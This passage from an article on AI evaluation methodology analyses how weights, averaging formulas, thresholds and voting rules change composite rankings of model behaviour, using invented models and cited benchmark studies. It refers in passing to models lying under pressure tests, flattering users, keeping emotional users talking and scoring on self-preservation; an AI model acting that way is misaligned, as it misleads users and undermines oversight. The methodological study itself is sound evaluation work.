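Suppose 1,000 typical conversations include 100 that invite flattery, 20 that tempt the model to lie and 200 hard factual questions. Suppose also that an instance of flattery or overconfidence does 1 unit of harm and a lie does 10. For A, the expected harm is (100 × 0.10 × 1) + (20 × 0.39 × 10) + (200 × 0.24 × 1) = 136 units. The same calculation gives 124 for B and 147 for C, so B is the safest.

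If a lie does only 5 units of harm, the totals are 97 for A, 104 for B and 122 for C, and A comes first. The two models tie when a lie does about 6.8 times as much harm as an instance of flattery. This method makes the disagreement more concrete, because people can argue more productively about how bad a lie is relative to flattery than about whether honesty should get a weight of 30% or 40%. The total also has a natural unit, so it is meaningful for a single model as well as for comparisons.

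The figures needed to calculate expected harm are hard to get. Developers can use their users' conversations to estimate how often each situation arises, but outsiders usually cannot. The failure rates come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that lies in 39% of pressure tests will lie far less often in ordinary use. If the tests inflate the rate of lying more than the rate of flattery, the expected harm will be wrong even with perfect estimates of severity. Average harm is also a poor guide to rare disasters, where a single failure may do more damage than thousands of flattering replies.

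The ranking also depends on who will use the model. At a law firm, a model might encounter many situations that encourage it to misstate a fact and few emotional users, while the reverse would hold in a companionship app. The same test results could then support different rankings for the two, without either being mistaken.

### Weights calculated from the data

Statistical methods are meant to set weights without relying on anyone's opinion. They calculate the weights from the models' results, so the weights can reflect only patterns in those results. Two of the common methods also weight the measures in opposite ways.

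Principal component analysis can weight each measure by its loading on the first component, so a measure counts more if it agrees with the others. In Petrova and Burden's data, the average loading is 0.907 for Non-Manipulation and 0.574 for Robustness. Prefill attacks, on which even Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores only 3.36 out of 5, would have about half the weight of deception. Self-preservation has a negative loading, so models would lose points for accepting shutdown.

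According to the OECD handbook, weights calculated this way correct for overlap between indicators and do not measure their theoretical importance. The weights also depend on technical details, such as how the factors are extracted. In the index of technological achievement, the university indicator has a weight of 16% with one standard extraction method and 2% with another.

CRITIC, a method from research on decision-making, rewards disagreement instead. A measure's weight is proportional to

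s × Σ (1 − r)

where s is the standard deviation of the scaled results and the sum runs over the measure's correlations with each of the other measures. A measure therefore counts more if it separates the models widely and adds information that the others lack.

For the invented models, the two methods put B at opposite ends of the ranking. The first principal component has a negative loading on honesty, so it ranks the models A, C, B, with the most honest one last. CRITIC, applied to the min-max scores, gives sycophancy 31.7% of the weight, honesty 41.4% and overconfidence 26.9%. B then comes first with 0.625, ahead of A with 0.586 and C with 0.448. Neither method requires the evaluator's opinion once it has been chosen, but the choice between them determines the ranking.

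*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses CRITIC to rank 158 benchmarks by how useful they still are. The three parts of the index measure how well a benchmark separates models, how much room for improvement it leaves, and how widely capable models use it. CRITIC gives them weights of 32.63%, 35.74% and 31.63%, which are close to equal thirds. Zhu and colleagues find that the ranking is more stable than with uniform weights when they add random noise to the scores or remove some models. This is good evidence that the ranking is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the weights are right, because a ranking that ignored the scores and the models entirely would be even more stable.

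Weighting by spread is sensible for choosing benchmarks, since a benchmark that no longer separates models has lost much of its use, but it is riskier for measures of conduct. In Petrova and Burden's results, the best and worst models are 2.44 points apart on sycophancy and 1.00 apart on producing harmful content. Weights proportional to these spreads would make sycophancy count more than twice as much as harmful content, only because most models already refuse to produce harmful content. If all developers fixed sycophancy, its weight would fall too, and scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

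A more modest use of statistics is to give less weight to unreliable measures. The handbook describes a model that does this by estimating the random error in each indicator. It also warns that favouring reliable data penalises whatever is difficult to measure. Deception over a long conversation is harder to test for than factual errors, so it would probably get less weight.

Evaluators have to make a similar judgement when measures overlap. Two near-identical tests of deception count the same behaviour twice, so evaluators often reduce the weight of strongly correlated measures. But strongly correlated measures can also capture different things. The handbook gives the example of an index of business readiness, in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. Someone still had to decide whether both deserved full weight, and evaluators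 likewise can't make that decision about two behaviours from their correlation alone.

### Letting the reader choose

A leaderboard can publish the separate results and let each reader set the weights. That way, a panel doesn't need to agree on values that differ among reasonable people.

Readers need more than sliders, because someone who sets honesty to 40% may think this makes it the most influential measure when its effective weight could be much lower. Questions about trade-offs would help more, such as how many extra flattering replies the reader would accept to avoid one lie. The leaderboard could also show the weights at which the order changes. For A and B, a reader who weights the other two behaviours equally would need to decide only whether honesty deserves more or less than 37.7%.

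A developer reading the ranking can choose the weights that favour its own model. The OECD handbook describes a formal version of this, called the benefit of the doubt, which gives each country the weights that put it in the best possible position. Under this method, Finland, the United States and Sweden all get the maximum score of 1 in the index of technological achievement. In the invented example, A, B and C would tie for first place, because each leads under some weighting. The method can show that a model is not the best under any weights, but it cannot be used to rank models that lead under different weights.

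Publishing a default ranking alongside the adjustable one limits this problem. Journalists and buyers then have a fixed ranking to compare against, and a company that quotes a different weighting has to explain why.

### Weights inside a measure

Evaluators also assign weights within a measure, before they combine it with others. The honesty score in MASK, for example, gives an evasive reply as much credit as a truthful one. Suppose model A lies in 39% of tests and never evades, while model B lies in 20% and evades in 40%. A scores 61 and B scores 80. If an evasion earned only half a point, A would still score 61, but B would fall to 60. That 20-point drop is larger than any plausible change in the weight of honesty as a whole would cause.

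The size of the penalty for wrong answers can also change the ranking. Suppose a factual test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −p for a wrong answer. One model answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right. Another answers 70 questions, gets 60 right and responds "I don't know" to the other 30. Their scores are 70 − 30p and 60 − 10p. The first model leads by 10 points with no penalty, ties with the second at a penalty of 0.5 and trails by 10 points at a penalty of 1.

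The penalty p also determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Guessing raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds p ÷ (1 + p), which is 33% for a penalty of 0.5, 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. An evaluator can therefore calculate the penalty from the level of confidence that users need, which is easier to defend than choosing a number because it looks moderate.

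A severity scale is another set of weights. When a judge scores conversations from 1 to 5 and the evaluator averages the scores, one complete failure lowers the average as much as four replies with minor imperfections. That may be acceptable for flattery about a poem, but it is hard to accept for advice to stop taking medication, where many users would prefer any number of slightly clumsy replies to a single dangerous one.

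Other scoring choices can affect a ranking more than the visible weights do. In Liu and Ren's benchmark, the bonus for consistency can raise a score by up to 25%, a limit they set by judgement. Removing the bonus reverses two pairs of models in the ranking: Gemma-3-27B overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5 overtakes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Replacing the three main weights with equal ones reverses only the second pair.

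### The classic defence of equal weights

The best-known argument for equal weights comes from psychology. Howard Wainer in 1976 and Robyn Dawes in 1979 considered formulas that predict an outcome, such as a student's later success, from several predictors. A statistician can fit the weights to past cases, but the fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. Wainer and Dawes argued that equal weights on standardised predictors usually predict almost as well, and sometimes better when the sample is small. Choosing the right predictors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome matter most.

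The argument works best when the predictors are positively correlated, because different weightings then produce nearly the same scores. For k standardised measures that all have the same correlation r with one another, the correlation between an equally weighted composite and one with weights w is

√[ (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k ÷ (r + (1 − r) × Σw²) ]

Doubling the weight of one of three measures produces a composite that has a correlation of 0.99 with the old one if r is 0.54, the average that Petrova and Burden found across their behaviours. If r is zero, the correlation is 0.94. For A, B and C, whose results conflict, the actual correlation is −0.03, so the second ranking is practically unrelated to the first.

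Behavioural composites seem to meet the correlation condition across a broad range of models, but may not among the few leading models a buyer is likely to compare.

The other condition, having an outcome to predict, is harder to meet. Wainer and Dawes could compare each formula's predictions with what later happened, but nobody has agreed on a single outcome that sycophancy, deception and overconfidence are supposed to predict. Petrova and Burden suggest comparing scores with incident reports and user complaints, but leave this for future work. Until someone does it, we can't conclude from the psychologists' result that equal weights are nearly as good as the best weights, because we can't identify the best weights without an outcome to predict.

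Equal weights are easy to explain, and an evaluator who uses them has fewer opportunities to adjust the result in favour of a particular model. These are reasons to use them as a default and to publish how other weights would change the ranking.

### What tests of weights have found

Liu and Ren's test is one of the more informative ones for a ranking of models. They recalculated their ranking with other weights and compared each version with the original using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. Equal weights give a tau of 0.929, which means that one of the 28 pairs among the eight models changed order.

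| Weights for wording, stance and content | Tau | First place |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 30% (published) | 1.000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Equal | 0.929 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| 10%, 70%, 20% | 0.929 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.929 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.857 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Stance only | 0.786 | Gemma-3-27B |

The same four models take the top four places under every combined rule, and the same two stay at the bottom. But Liu and Ren call the order of the top three an artefact of the weights and decline to name a winner. The three models' margins of error also overlap.

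DeepSeek-V3.2's first place is less secure than it looks in the table. It leads under all five combined weightings, but they all give the change in content a weight of at least 20%. Its advantage comes from that measure, on which it has a scaled score of 1.000 and its two closest rivals each have 0.855. If the other two measures keep their relative weights, Gemma-3-27B takes the lead once the weight of content falls below about 17%. A weight that low is a serious possibility, because Liu and Ren themselves consider the measure flawed. It compares a different pair of prompts from the other two, and they suggest correcting it or reporting it separately.

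*AgentPulse* (2026) ranks 50 AI agents by a composite of four factors, and changing any one weight by 10 percentage points moves no agent by more than one place. A, B and C would pass the same test, even though raising honesty's weight by 10 points from one third makes B overtake A for first place. Studies that use this test should also report whether the leader changes.

Two rankings can also correlate highly even when many of the ranked items change tier. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) ranks countries and the European Union by how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI. Changing its two largest weights by 5 percentage points gives ranks that correlate above 0.99 with the originals, and at most two jurisdictions change tier. An extreme redistribution, which puts 30% on each of two categories and 10% on each of the other four, still gives a correlation of 0.957, but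 ten jurisdictions change tier.

The middle of a ranking is usually the least stable part. The statistical audit of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) compared the index's weights for three groups of indicators (0.6, 0.1 and 0.3) with equal weights. This and other changes of method mattered for a few countries, mostly those with middling ranks. The models in sixth to eighteenth place in Prolific's ranking are also close together, so their order probably depends more on the weights than the order of the top three does.

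None of these tests changes the sign of a weight. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) placed groups of ten AI agents in a simulated residential facility where an authority figure made increasingly coercive demands. A "collective pathology index" scores each group by combining three z-scores with weights of equal size. It adds the z-scores for the share of replies with private thoughts and the share with sexual content, and subtracts the z-score for the share with protective statements.

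Fukui also builds a second index from the same three components by reversing two signs. Protective statements, which count as good in the first index, raise the score in the second, and sexual content lowers it. A higher score is supposed to indicate dissociation, meaning talk about safety that does not lead to safer conduct. When Fukui instructed more of the agents to refuse harm and protect vulnerable people, the first index improved in eight of 16 languages, while the second got worse in 15. Varying the size of the weights cannot test the choice of signs, because that choice depends on what the behaviour means.

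## Averages, worst-case rules and votes

Once the measures have scales and weights, the evaluator needs a formula to combine them. The formula determines how far a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another, which is called compensation. Changing the formula can change the order of the models even if the weights stay the same.

Finland came first in the index of technological achievement under all five weighting methods. When Nardo and colleagues kept the weights equal and changed the formula, Finland fell to second with a geometric mean and third with a vote among the indicators. South Korea was fifth with the ordinary average, ninth with the vote and sixteenth with the geometric mean.

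The invented models A, B and C are just as sensitive. This table uses equal weights throughout:

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 75.7 | 74.3 | 72.0 | A, B, C |
| Geometric mean | 74.7 | 74.2 | 71.6 | A, B, C |
| Harmonic mean | 73.8 | 74.1 | 71.2 | B, A, C |
| Closeness to 100 on every measure | 72.9 | 74.0 | 71.1 | B, A, C |
| Minimum | 61 | 70 | 62 | B, C, A |
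| Sum of ranks (lower is better) | 5 | 6 | 7 | A, B, C |
| Pairwise majority (opponents beaten) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |

### Means

The arithmetic mean, Σwx, multiplies each result x by its weight w and adds the products. It lets a good result on one measure fully compensate for a bad result on another, because the exchange rate between the two stays the same however bad one result already is. Nardo and colleagues give the example of one country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another that scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although the first is close to the bottom on three of the indicators.

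An arithmetic mean also assumes that a change in one measure matters equally whatever the other scores are. Nardo and colleagues cite experiments in which several air pollutants together damaged plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. Behaviours could interact in the same way. A model that praises a user's bad business plan does more harm if it also claims to be certain, because the user then has less reason to check.

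The geometric mean multiplies the results instead of adding them. With equal weights, it is the k-th root of the product of k results. With unequal weights, each result is raised to the power of its weight before multiplying (Πxʷ). The two countries score 2.14 and 6 under this formula. A one-point gain on a weak indicator raises the first country's score by 19%, while the same gain raises the second country's by only 4%, so improving the weakest results raises the score most. For the invented models, the geometric mean cuts A's lead over B from 1.3 points to 0.5.

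The geometric mean works only with results above zero, so it can fail when combined with min-max scaling, which gives 0 to the worst model on each measure. A is worst on honesty, B on sycophancy and C on overconfidence, so all three would score zero.

Switching from pass rates to failure rates also matters with a geometric mean, unlike with an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean of failure rates rewards the unevenness that a geometric mean of pass rates penalises. A's failure rates of 10%, 39% and 24% have a geometric mean of 21.1%, compared with 25.3% for B, so A's lead grows to 4.2 points. A model that never flattered anyone would get a perfect overall score of zero even if it lied in every honesty test.

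Both formulas belong to a family called power means:

power mean = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₖᵖ) ÷ k)^(1/p)

The power mean is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. It is the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the minimum score as p falls further. Model B overtakes model A at a p of about −0.6. Publishing rankings for several values of p shows readers how much the order depends on tolerance for uneven results.

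### Distance to a perfect score

Li and colleagues combine a safety score x and a capability score y, both from 0 to 1, with this formula:

overall score = 1 − √[((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) ÷ 2]

The formula squares each shortfall from a perfect score, so one large shortfall lowers the result more than two moderate ones with the same total. A model with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.64, while a model with 0.7 on both gets 0.70, although both have an arithmetic mean of 0.70. Li and colleagues also considered the root mean square of the scores themselves but rejected it because it doesn't promote balance. It ranks the uneven model higher, at 0.73 against 0.70.

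Libra-Leaderboard applies the formula only to the two totals, so the safety average can still hide a severe weakness, as it did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An evaluator who wants balance among behaviours has to apply the formula to the individual behaviour scores. For three measures in per cent, the formula becomes 100 minus the square root of the average squared shortfall from 100. A's shortfalls are 10, 39 and 24 and B's are 30, 20 and 27, so B scores about one point higher.

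All these formulas imply an exchange rate between behaviours. The next table shows, for small changes and equal weights, how many points a model must gain on sycophancy to offset losing one point on honesty.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Geometric mean | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Closeness to 100 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Minimum | No gain is enough | None needed |

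Doubling the weight of honesty doubles the rate in the first four rows. A needs to gain more points on sycophancy than B does to make up for losing a point of honesty, because A is weak on honesty and already strong on sycophancy. Under the closeness rule, A could hardly make up for the loss, since it has only 10 points left to gain on sycophancy.

### Minimums and thresholds

Scoring each model by its worst result removes compensation altogether. A developer can then raise a model's score only by improving its weakest behaviour.

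A serious weakness of the minimum is that it compares results across different tests. A ranks below C because its 61 on honesty is lower than C's 62 on overconfidence, but the honesty test may just be harder. If an easier version raised every model's honesty score by 10 points, A's worst result would become 71. B's would still be its 70 on sycophancy, so A would move from last place to first. The same change would not affect the order under an arithmetic mean.

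Scoring each model by its lowest category can also turn a broad composite into a ranking on one difficult test. In Petrova and Burden's study, this rule would rank 14 of the 24 models on Robustness alone.

Required thresholds are more flexible. The evaluator sets a minimum result for certain behaviours, excludes or flags any model below it, and ranks the rest by their mean. If honesty must be at least 65%, A is excluded and B leads C by 74.3 to 72.0. Above the threshold, good results can still make up for mediocre ones.

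The ranking then depends heavily on the limit. A stays in first place with a limit of 60% but is removed with a limit of 62%, although its conduct is the same and a few tests could account for the difference. As with fixed anchors, the evaluator should set the limit before seeing any results.

### Counting places and votes

The remaining rules use only the order of the models on each measure, so an evaluator can combine a calibration error with a judge's rating without putting them on a common scale.

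The most common version averages each model's ranks. If there are no ties, the same order comes from the mean win rate (the share of opponents a model beats, averaged over all the measures) and the Borda count (which gives points for each place). Model A leads with ranks of 1, 3 and 1, which sum to 5, and model B follows with 3, 1 and 2, which sum to 6.

Now suppose the evaluator adds two weak models, D (60, 70, 50) and E (58, 68, 48).

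| Model | Rank sum, three models | Win rate, three models | Rank sum, five models | Win rate, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 67% | 7 | 67% |
| B | 6 | 50% | 6 | 75% |
| C | 7 | 33% | 7 | 67% |
| D | – | – | 11 | 33% |
| E | – | – | 14 | 8% |

B is now first. D and E are worse than both A and B on sycophancy and overconfidence, but they rank between the two on honesty. This moves A from third to fifth on honesty, four places behind B instead of two. Adding D caused a similar reversal under min-max scaling.

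Pairwise majority avoids this because it compares two models at a time. Each measure counts as one vote for the model with the better result, and the model with more votes wins that comparison. A beats B on sycophancy and overconfidence, so it wins by two votes to one whether or not D and E are in the list.

In a vote, a measure's weight is the number of votes it casts, not the rate at which a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. Nardo and colleagues calculate a model's support against a rival by adding the weights of the measures on which it does better, plus half the weights of those on which the two tie. The size of each lead has no effect. They argue that weights can represent the importance of measures only under a rule of this type.

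With three measures, no ties and every weight below 50%, any two measures together outweigh the third, so the pairwise results are the same as with equal weights. B therefore overtakes A only when honesty's weight passes 50%, compared with 37.7% under the arithmetic mean. Above 50%, honesty alone determines every pairwise result.

Ignoring the size of the leads is also the main danger of voting. If A's honesty fell from 61% to 5%, its arithmetic mean would drop to 57, but A would still beat B and C by two votes to one and rank first. Nardo and colleagues describe voting as fully non-compensatory, which is true in the sense that points gained on one measure cannot make up for points lost on another. But a model that is excellent on two measures and terrible on a third can still rank first.

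More sophisticated voting rules can have the same defect. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a rule that picks a model, or a random mix of models, that no rival beats on average. When applied to people's preferences between pairs of replies, the rule could favour models that do very badly on particular tasks or for particular groups of users. They propose a variant that optimises the worst case over plausible changes in the preference data. This brings the size of a failure back into the calculation, but users of the variant must decide which changes are plausible.

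### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority can also produce a cycle, a problem the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described. Suppose C had passed 91% of the sycophancy tests instead of 79%. A would still beat B on sycophancy and overconfidence, and B would still beat C on honesty and overconfidence, but C would now beat A on sycophancy and honesty. No ranking agrees with all three results. Rank sums wouldn't settle the order either, because all three models would have 6.

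The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule of this kind escapes every such problem. His theorem applies when there are at least three models and at least two measures, and the rule uses only the order of the models on each measure. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of orders.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
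- If every measure puts one model above another, so does the ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how each measure orders those two.
- No single measure decides every comparison regardless of the others.

Mean rank breaks the fourth condition, as D and E showed. Pairwise majority meets the fourth but breaks the second. Ranking the models by honesty alone would meet every condition except the last.

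Arrow's theorem does not rule out a composite based on scores, because scores contain more information than the order of the models. An arithmetic mean of pass rates on a fixed scale always gives a complete ranking without cycles, respects unanimity and lets every measure count. It breaks the fourth condition as literally stated, since B could overtake A if the gaps between their scores changed while each measure still ranked them in the same order. But a third model never affects the order of A and B, which is the part of that condition that matters most for a leaderboard.

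Averaging raw scores assumes that a point on one measure is comparable with a point on another. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, warn that if the scales differ, one test can almost entirely determine the average. Rescaling with min-max scaling or z-scores puts the measures on a common scale, but it makes each model's score depend on which other models are included, which averaging raw scores avoids.

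### Cycles and reversals in a real benchmark

Arrow's theorem shows that every order-based rule fails for some combination of orders, but not how often those combinations occur. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) investigated their frequency in *Beyond Arrow*, using data from HELM MMLU, which tests 23 language models on 57 subjects and records accuracy, response time, answer length and other metrics.

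In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this one in 51 of the 57 subjects.

They also ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added a sixteenth. In 44 subjects, this reversed the order of at least one pair of the original models. In world history, the added model was Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, because Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5.

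Both counts make the problems look more common than a typical user would find them. A subject is classed as cyclic if any three models form a cycle on any three of six metrics, and 22 models give about 30,000 combinations of three models and three metrics. In a broader test with sets of three to nine models, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% for random orders. When the three metrics were accuracy, time and length, voting gave a consistent ranking in 3,825 of 4,731 cases (81%).

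Gordienko and colleagues then looked for patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. They concentrate on three:

- **Single-peaked orders.** The models fit on one line, such as from small to large, so that each measure has a favourite point on the line and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction.
- **Group-separable orders.** Within any set of three or more models, some group is entirely above or entirely below the rest on every measure.
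- **Near-consensus.** Any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two guarantees hold only when the number of measures is odd. If any of the patterns holds, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's conditions except the first, which does not apply because the measures do not produce every possible combination of orders.

The rankings of A, B and C are not single-peaked, because each model comes last on some measure, and single-peaked rankings never put the middle model last. They are group-separable, because A is always either first or last, and this is why the majority vote gives a ranking without a cycle. Raising C's sycophancy result to 91% puts A second on that measure, so the rankings are no longer group-separable and the majority vote produces the cycle.

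These patterns prevent reversals only under pairwise majority. The rankings of models A to E are also group-separable, yet mean rank still puts B ahead of A after D and E are added.

When none of the patterns holds, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether the majority ranking is consistent anyway. If it isn't, one model may still beat all the others. If none does, the evaluator can publish the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. In the cyclic version of the example, A, B and C all beat D, so a buyer would get a shortlist of those three.

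### What carries over to behaviour

Accuracy, time and length naturally pull against each other, since a more accurate model is often slower. Behaviours may conflict less. Gordienko and colleagues found that the choice of metrics makes a large difference:

| Metrics used | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
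| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

Behavioural measures probably fall somewhere between the extremes. The 37 behaviours in Petrova and Burden's study had an average correlation of 0.54, which suggests few cycles among models of widely different quality. However, the four accuracy metrics in HELM are close to four ways of marking the same answers, and no two behaviours are that similar. Another data set that Gordienko and colleagues tested is a closer parallel. It contains scores for six classification programs on accuracy and two forms of robustness. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking on 51 of the 63 tasks and a clear winner on 60.

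Voting is less likely to produce a consistent ranking when a leaderboard has many models. With three metrics, the share of consistent rankings in HELM MMLU fell from 98% for three models to 80% for nine, and Prolific ranks 24 models. The Risk Index has six tests, so a vote between two models could end in a three-all tie. Models that behave similarly also win many tests narrowly, and a vote counts a lead of half a point as much as a lead of 40. An evaluator can treat small gaps as abstentions, as Gordienko and colleagues did in their search for cycles.

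Conflict between measures also makes averages unstable. Zhang and Hardt compared how much the order of models varies between a benchmark's tasks, which they call diversity, with how much irrelevant changes can alter the final ranking. For score-based benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, which has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. For rank-based benchmarks, they started with the top fifth of the models and added others from the rest.

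Diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 across the score-based benchmarks and 0.61 across the rank-based ones. The method searches for the most damaging change and can almost eliminate a task, so it measures how much a ranking can change in the worst case rather than how much it ordinarily changes. But even when at least half of each task's answers stayed intact, the search could reverse the order of 13% of model pairs on OpenLLM, a benchmark of six very different tasks. A composite of sycophancy, deception and overconfidence is useful because the three behaviours are different, but their differences also make the combined ranking fragile.

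### Choosing a voting rule

Voting rules do not always agree with one another. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) compared five of them with the arithmetic mean by re-ranking the systems on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older tests of language understanding. All five agreed with the mean on the winner for GLUE, but three disagreed with it on SuperGLUE. The human baseline on GLUE rose by as many as 13 places, partly because people were best at several tasks and some voting rules give extra credit for first places.

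Rofin and colleagues also added systems one by one and counted how often a new system changed the order of an existing pair. On GLUE, the Borda count allowed about eight such changes on average and the arithmetic mean allowed none. The Copeland rule, which scores each system by the number of opponents it beats minus the number that beat it, allowed about three. A more stable rule can distinguish fewer systems, though. A rule that counts only first places allowed fewer changes than Borda but left 25 ties among 30 systems.

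Mean win rate looks weak in these comparisons, but in a separate study it was harder to rig than the arithmetic mean or pairwise majority. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to bring it to first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 12 under pairwise majority. A developer who cheats on half the tasks gains little under mean win rate if the model still loses to thousands of others on the other half.

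That result assumes that training on a task makes the model the best at it, and it concerns long lists of tasks. With only three behaviours, a model that ranks first on any two wins every majority vote. The result also doesn't cover cheating by adding models, and mean win rate is especially vulnerable to this. An evaluator who controls which models are ranked therefore has more reason to use mean win rate than one who accepts submissions from anyone.

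### When a failure should not be offset

With an arithmetic mean, a high enough score for politeness can make up for a low score for honesty. This is reasonable if the failures are mild and the same person experiences both the good and the bad behaviour. For example, a user may be happy with a model that gives slightly too much praise but very reliable facts.

Averaging is much harder to defend for severe deception. If a model misleads someone about a drug's side effects, its refusal to flatter other users doesn't help that person. Deception can also make other measures less informative. For example, a model's stated confidence is useful only if the model reports it honestly, so a good overconfidence result should count for less when the honesty result is poor, but an average gives it the same weight either way.

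On the other hand, never letting a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another has implausible consequences. If honesty always came first, a model that lied in 20% of tests would rank above one that lied in 21%, even if the second were far better at everything else. The honesty test also covers lies that differ greatly in seriousness, from a misleading press statement to a concealed danger, and a strict rule applied to the overall lying rate would treat them all as equally serious.

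Partial compensation between measures may not protect a user who needs a minimum score on one of them. In aiXamine, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o on jailbreaks would have outweighed its deficit on privacy even under a geometric mean. GPT-4o trailed by 38.8 points on jailbreaks, so it scored at most 61.2 there, and the product of the jailbreak and privacy scores was at least 24% higher for GPT-5. A required privacy score of 80 would have excluded GPT-5 and kept GPT-4o.

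Thresholds suit failures that would rule out a model on their own, while other failures can be averaged. The evaluator can define what counts as such a failure in a single transcript, for instance a lie that puts someone's health at risk, and limit how many a model may produce. The table can still list models over the limit, with their failure counts but no rank.

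## What happens when a behaviour is left out

A composite gives no weight at all to a behaviour that it omits. The weights and the formula only divide influence among the measures that the evaluator has included, so the choice of measures can settle who comes first before either matters. In the invented example, every omission changes the order or the margin at the top:

| Measure left out | A | B | C | First place |
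|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 74.3 | 72.0 | A |
| Sycophancy | 68.5 | 76.5 | 68.5 | B |
| Honesty | 83.0 | 71.5 | 70.5 | A |
| Overconfidence | 75.5 | 75.0 | 77.0 | C |

When one behaviour is left out at a time, each model leads one of the three resulting rankings, so each developer would like a different behaviour to be left out. C ranks first when overconfidence is left out, although it is second best on both remaining measures. When honesty is left out, A's lead over B grows from 1.3 points to 11.5, and readers can't tell from the ranking that A lies more often than the other two.

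### Leaving out one measure at a time

Statisticians call this recalculation a leave-one-out analysis. The evaluator removes each measure in turn, scales the remaining weights back up to 100% and checks whether the order changes. If one model leads another by d points overall and by g points on the removed measure, which had weight w, its new lead is

(d − w × g) ÷ (1 − w)

Leaving out a behaviour reverses the order of two models if w × g, the behaviour's weight times the leader's advantage on it, is larger than d, the leader's composite lead. A leads B by 1.3 points on the composite. A is 20 points ahead on sycophancy, which at a weight of one third contributes 6.7 points to that lead, so B is ahead by 8 points when sycophancy is left out and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one. Overconfidence contributes only 1 point, so A still leads by 0.5 points without it.

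A composite with many measures passes this test more easily. If a measure has 5% of the weight and the lead is 2 points, removing it reverses the order only if the leader was more than 40 points ahead on it. When MIT Media Lab left out each of ImpactBench's component benchmarks in turn, the differences between conversations with teenagers and with adults remained, and so did the groupings of models, but some neighbouring models swapped places. The broad pattern therefore doesn't depend on any single benchmark, but the order of two neighbouring models isn't enough for a buyer to choose between them.

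Removing a whole area of behaviour would be a harsher test. In privacy and security, the ten models passed 80.6% of the measures of good behaviour and 72.8% of the measures of harmful behaviour. In learning and skill development, the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. Leaving the learning area out of ImpactBench would make all ten models look better than they are.

Smaller omissions can mislead in the same way. In emotional conversations, models often encouraged healthy coping, but in all but 1.7% of cases they tried to keep the user talking. An evaluator who tested coping but not engagement would have reported a strength and missed a nearly universal failure. Because the models share this failure, leaving it out might not change the ranking, but it would make all their scores misleading. MIT Media Lab notes that even its top-ranked models fall behind on specific benchmarks.

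Readers need the separate test scores to run a leave-one-out analysis themselves. When the Center for AI Safety announced the Risk Index, it gave Claude Opus 4.5's average of 33.6 but not the six scores. Those scores must total 201.6, so removing one test would leave an average of 20.3 if the model had scored 100 on it and 40.3 if it had scored 0. Readers therefore can't tell much from the average alone about how far the model's first place depends on any one test.

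An evaluator can also leave out individual results instead of whole measures. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied rankings such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model uses these comparisons to estimate a strength for each language model. Huang and colleagues searched for the few comparisons whose removal would change the ranking most, and found that dropping 0.003% of all comparisons could change which language model came first.

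The invented ranking is fragile in the same way. If each percentage came from 100 tests, dropping five sycophancy tests that A passed and B failed would put B ahead, 75.6 to 75.5. Because those tests are picked specifically to reverse the ranking, the result shows how little evidence separates the top two models, but not how often their order would reverse by chance.

### How large a hidden difference would have to be

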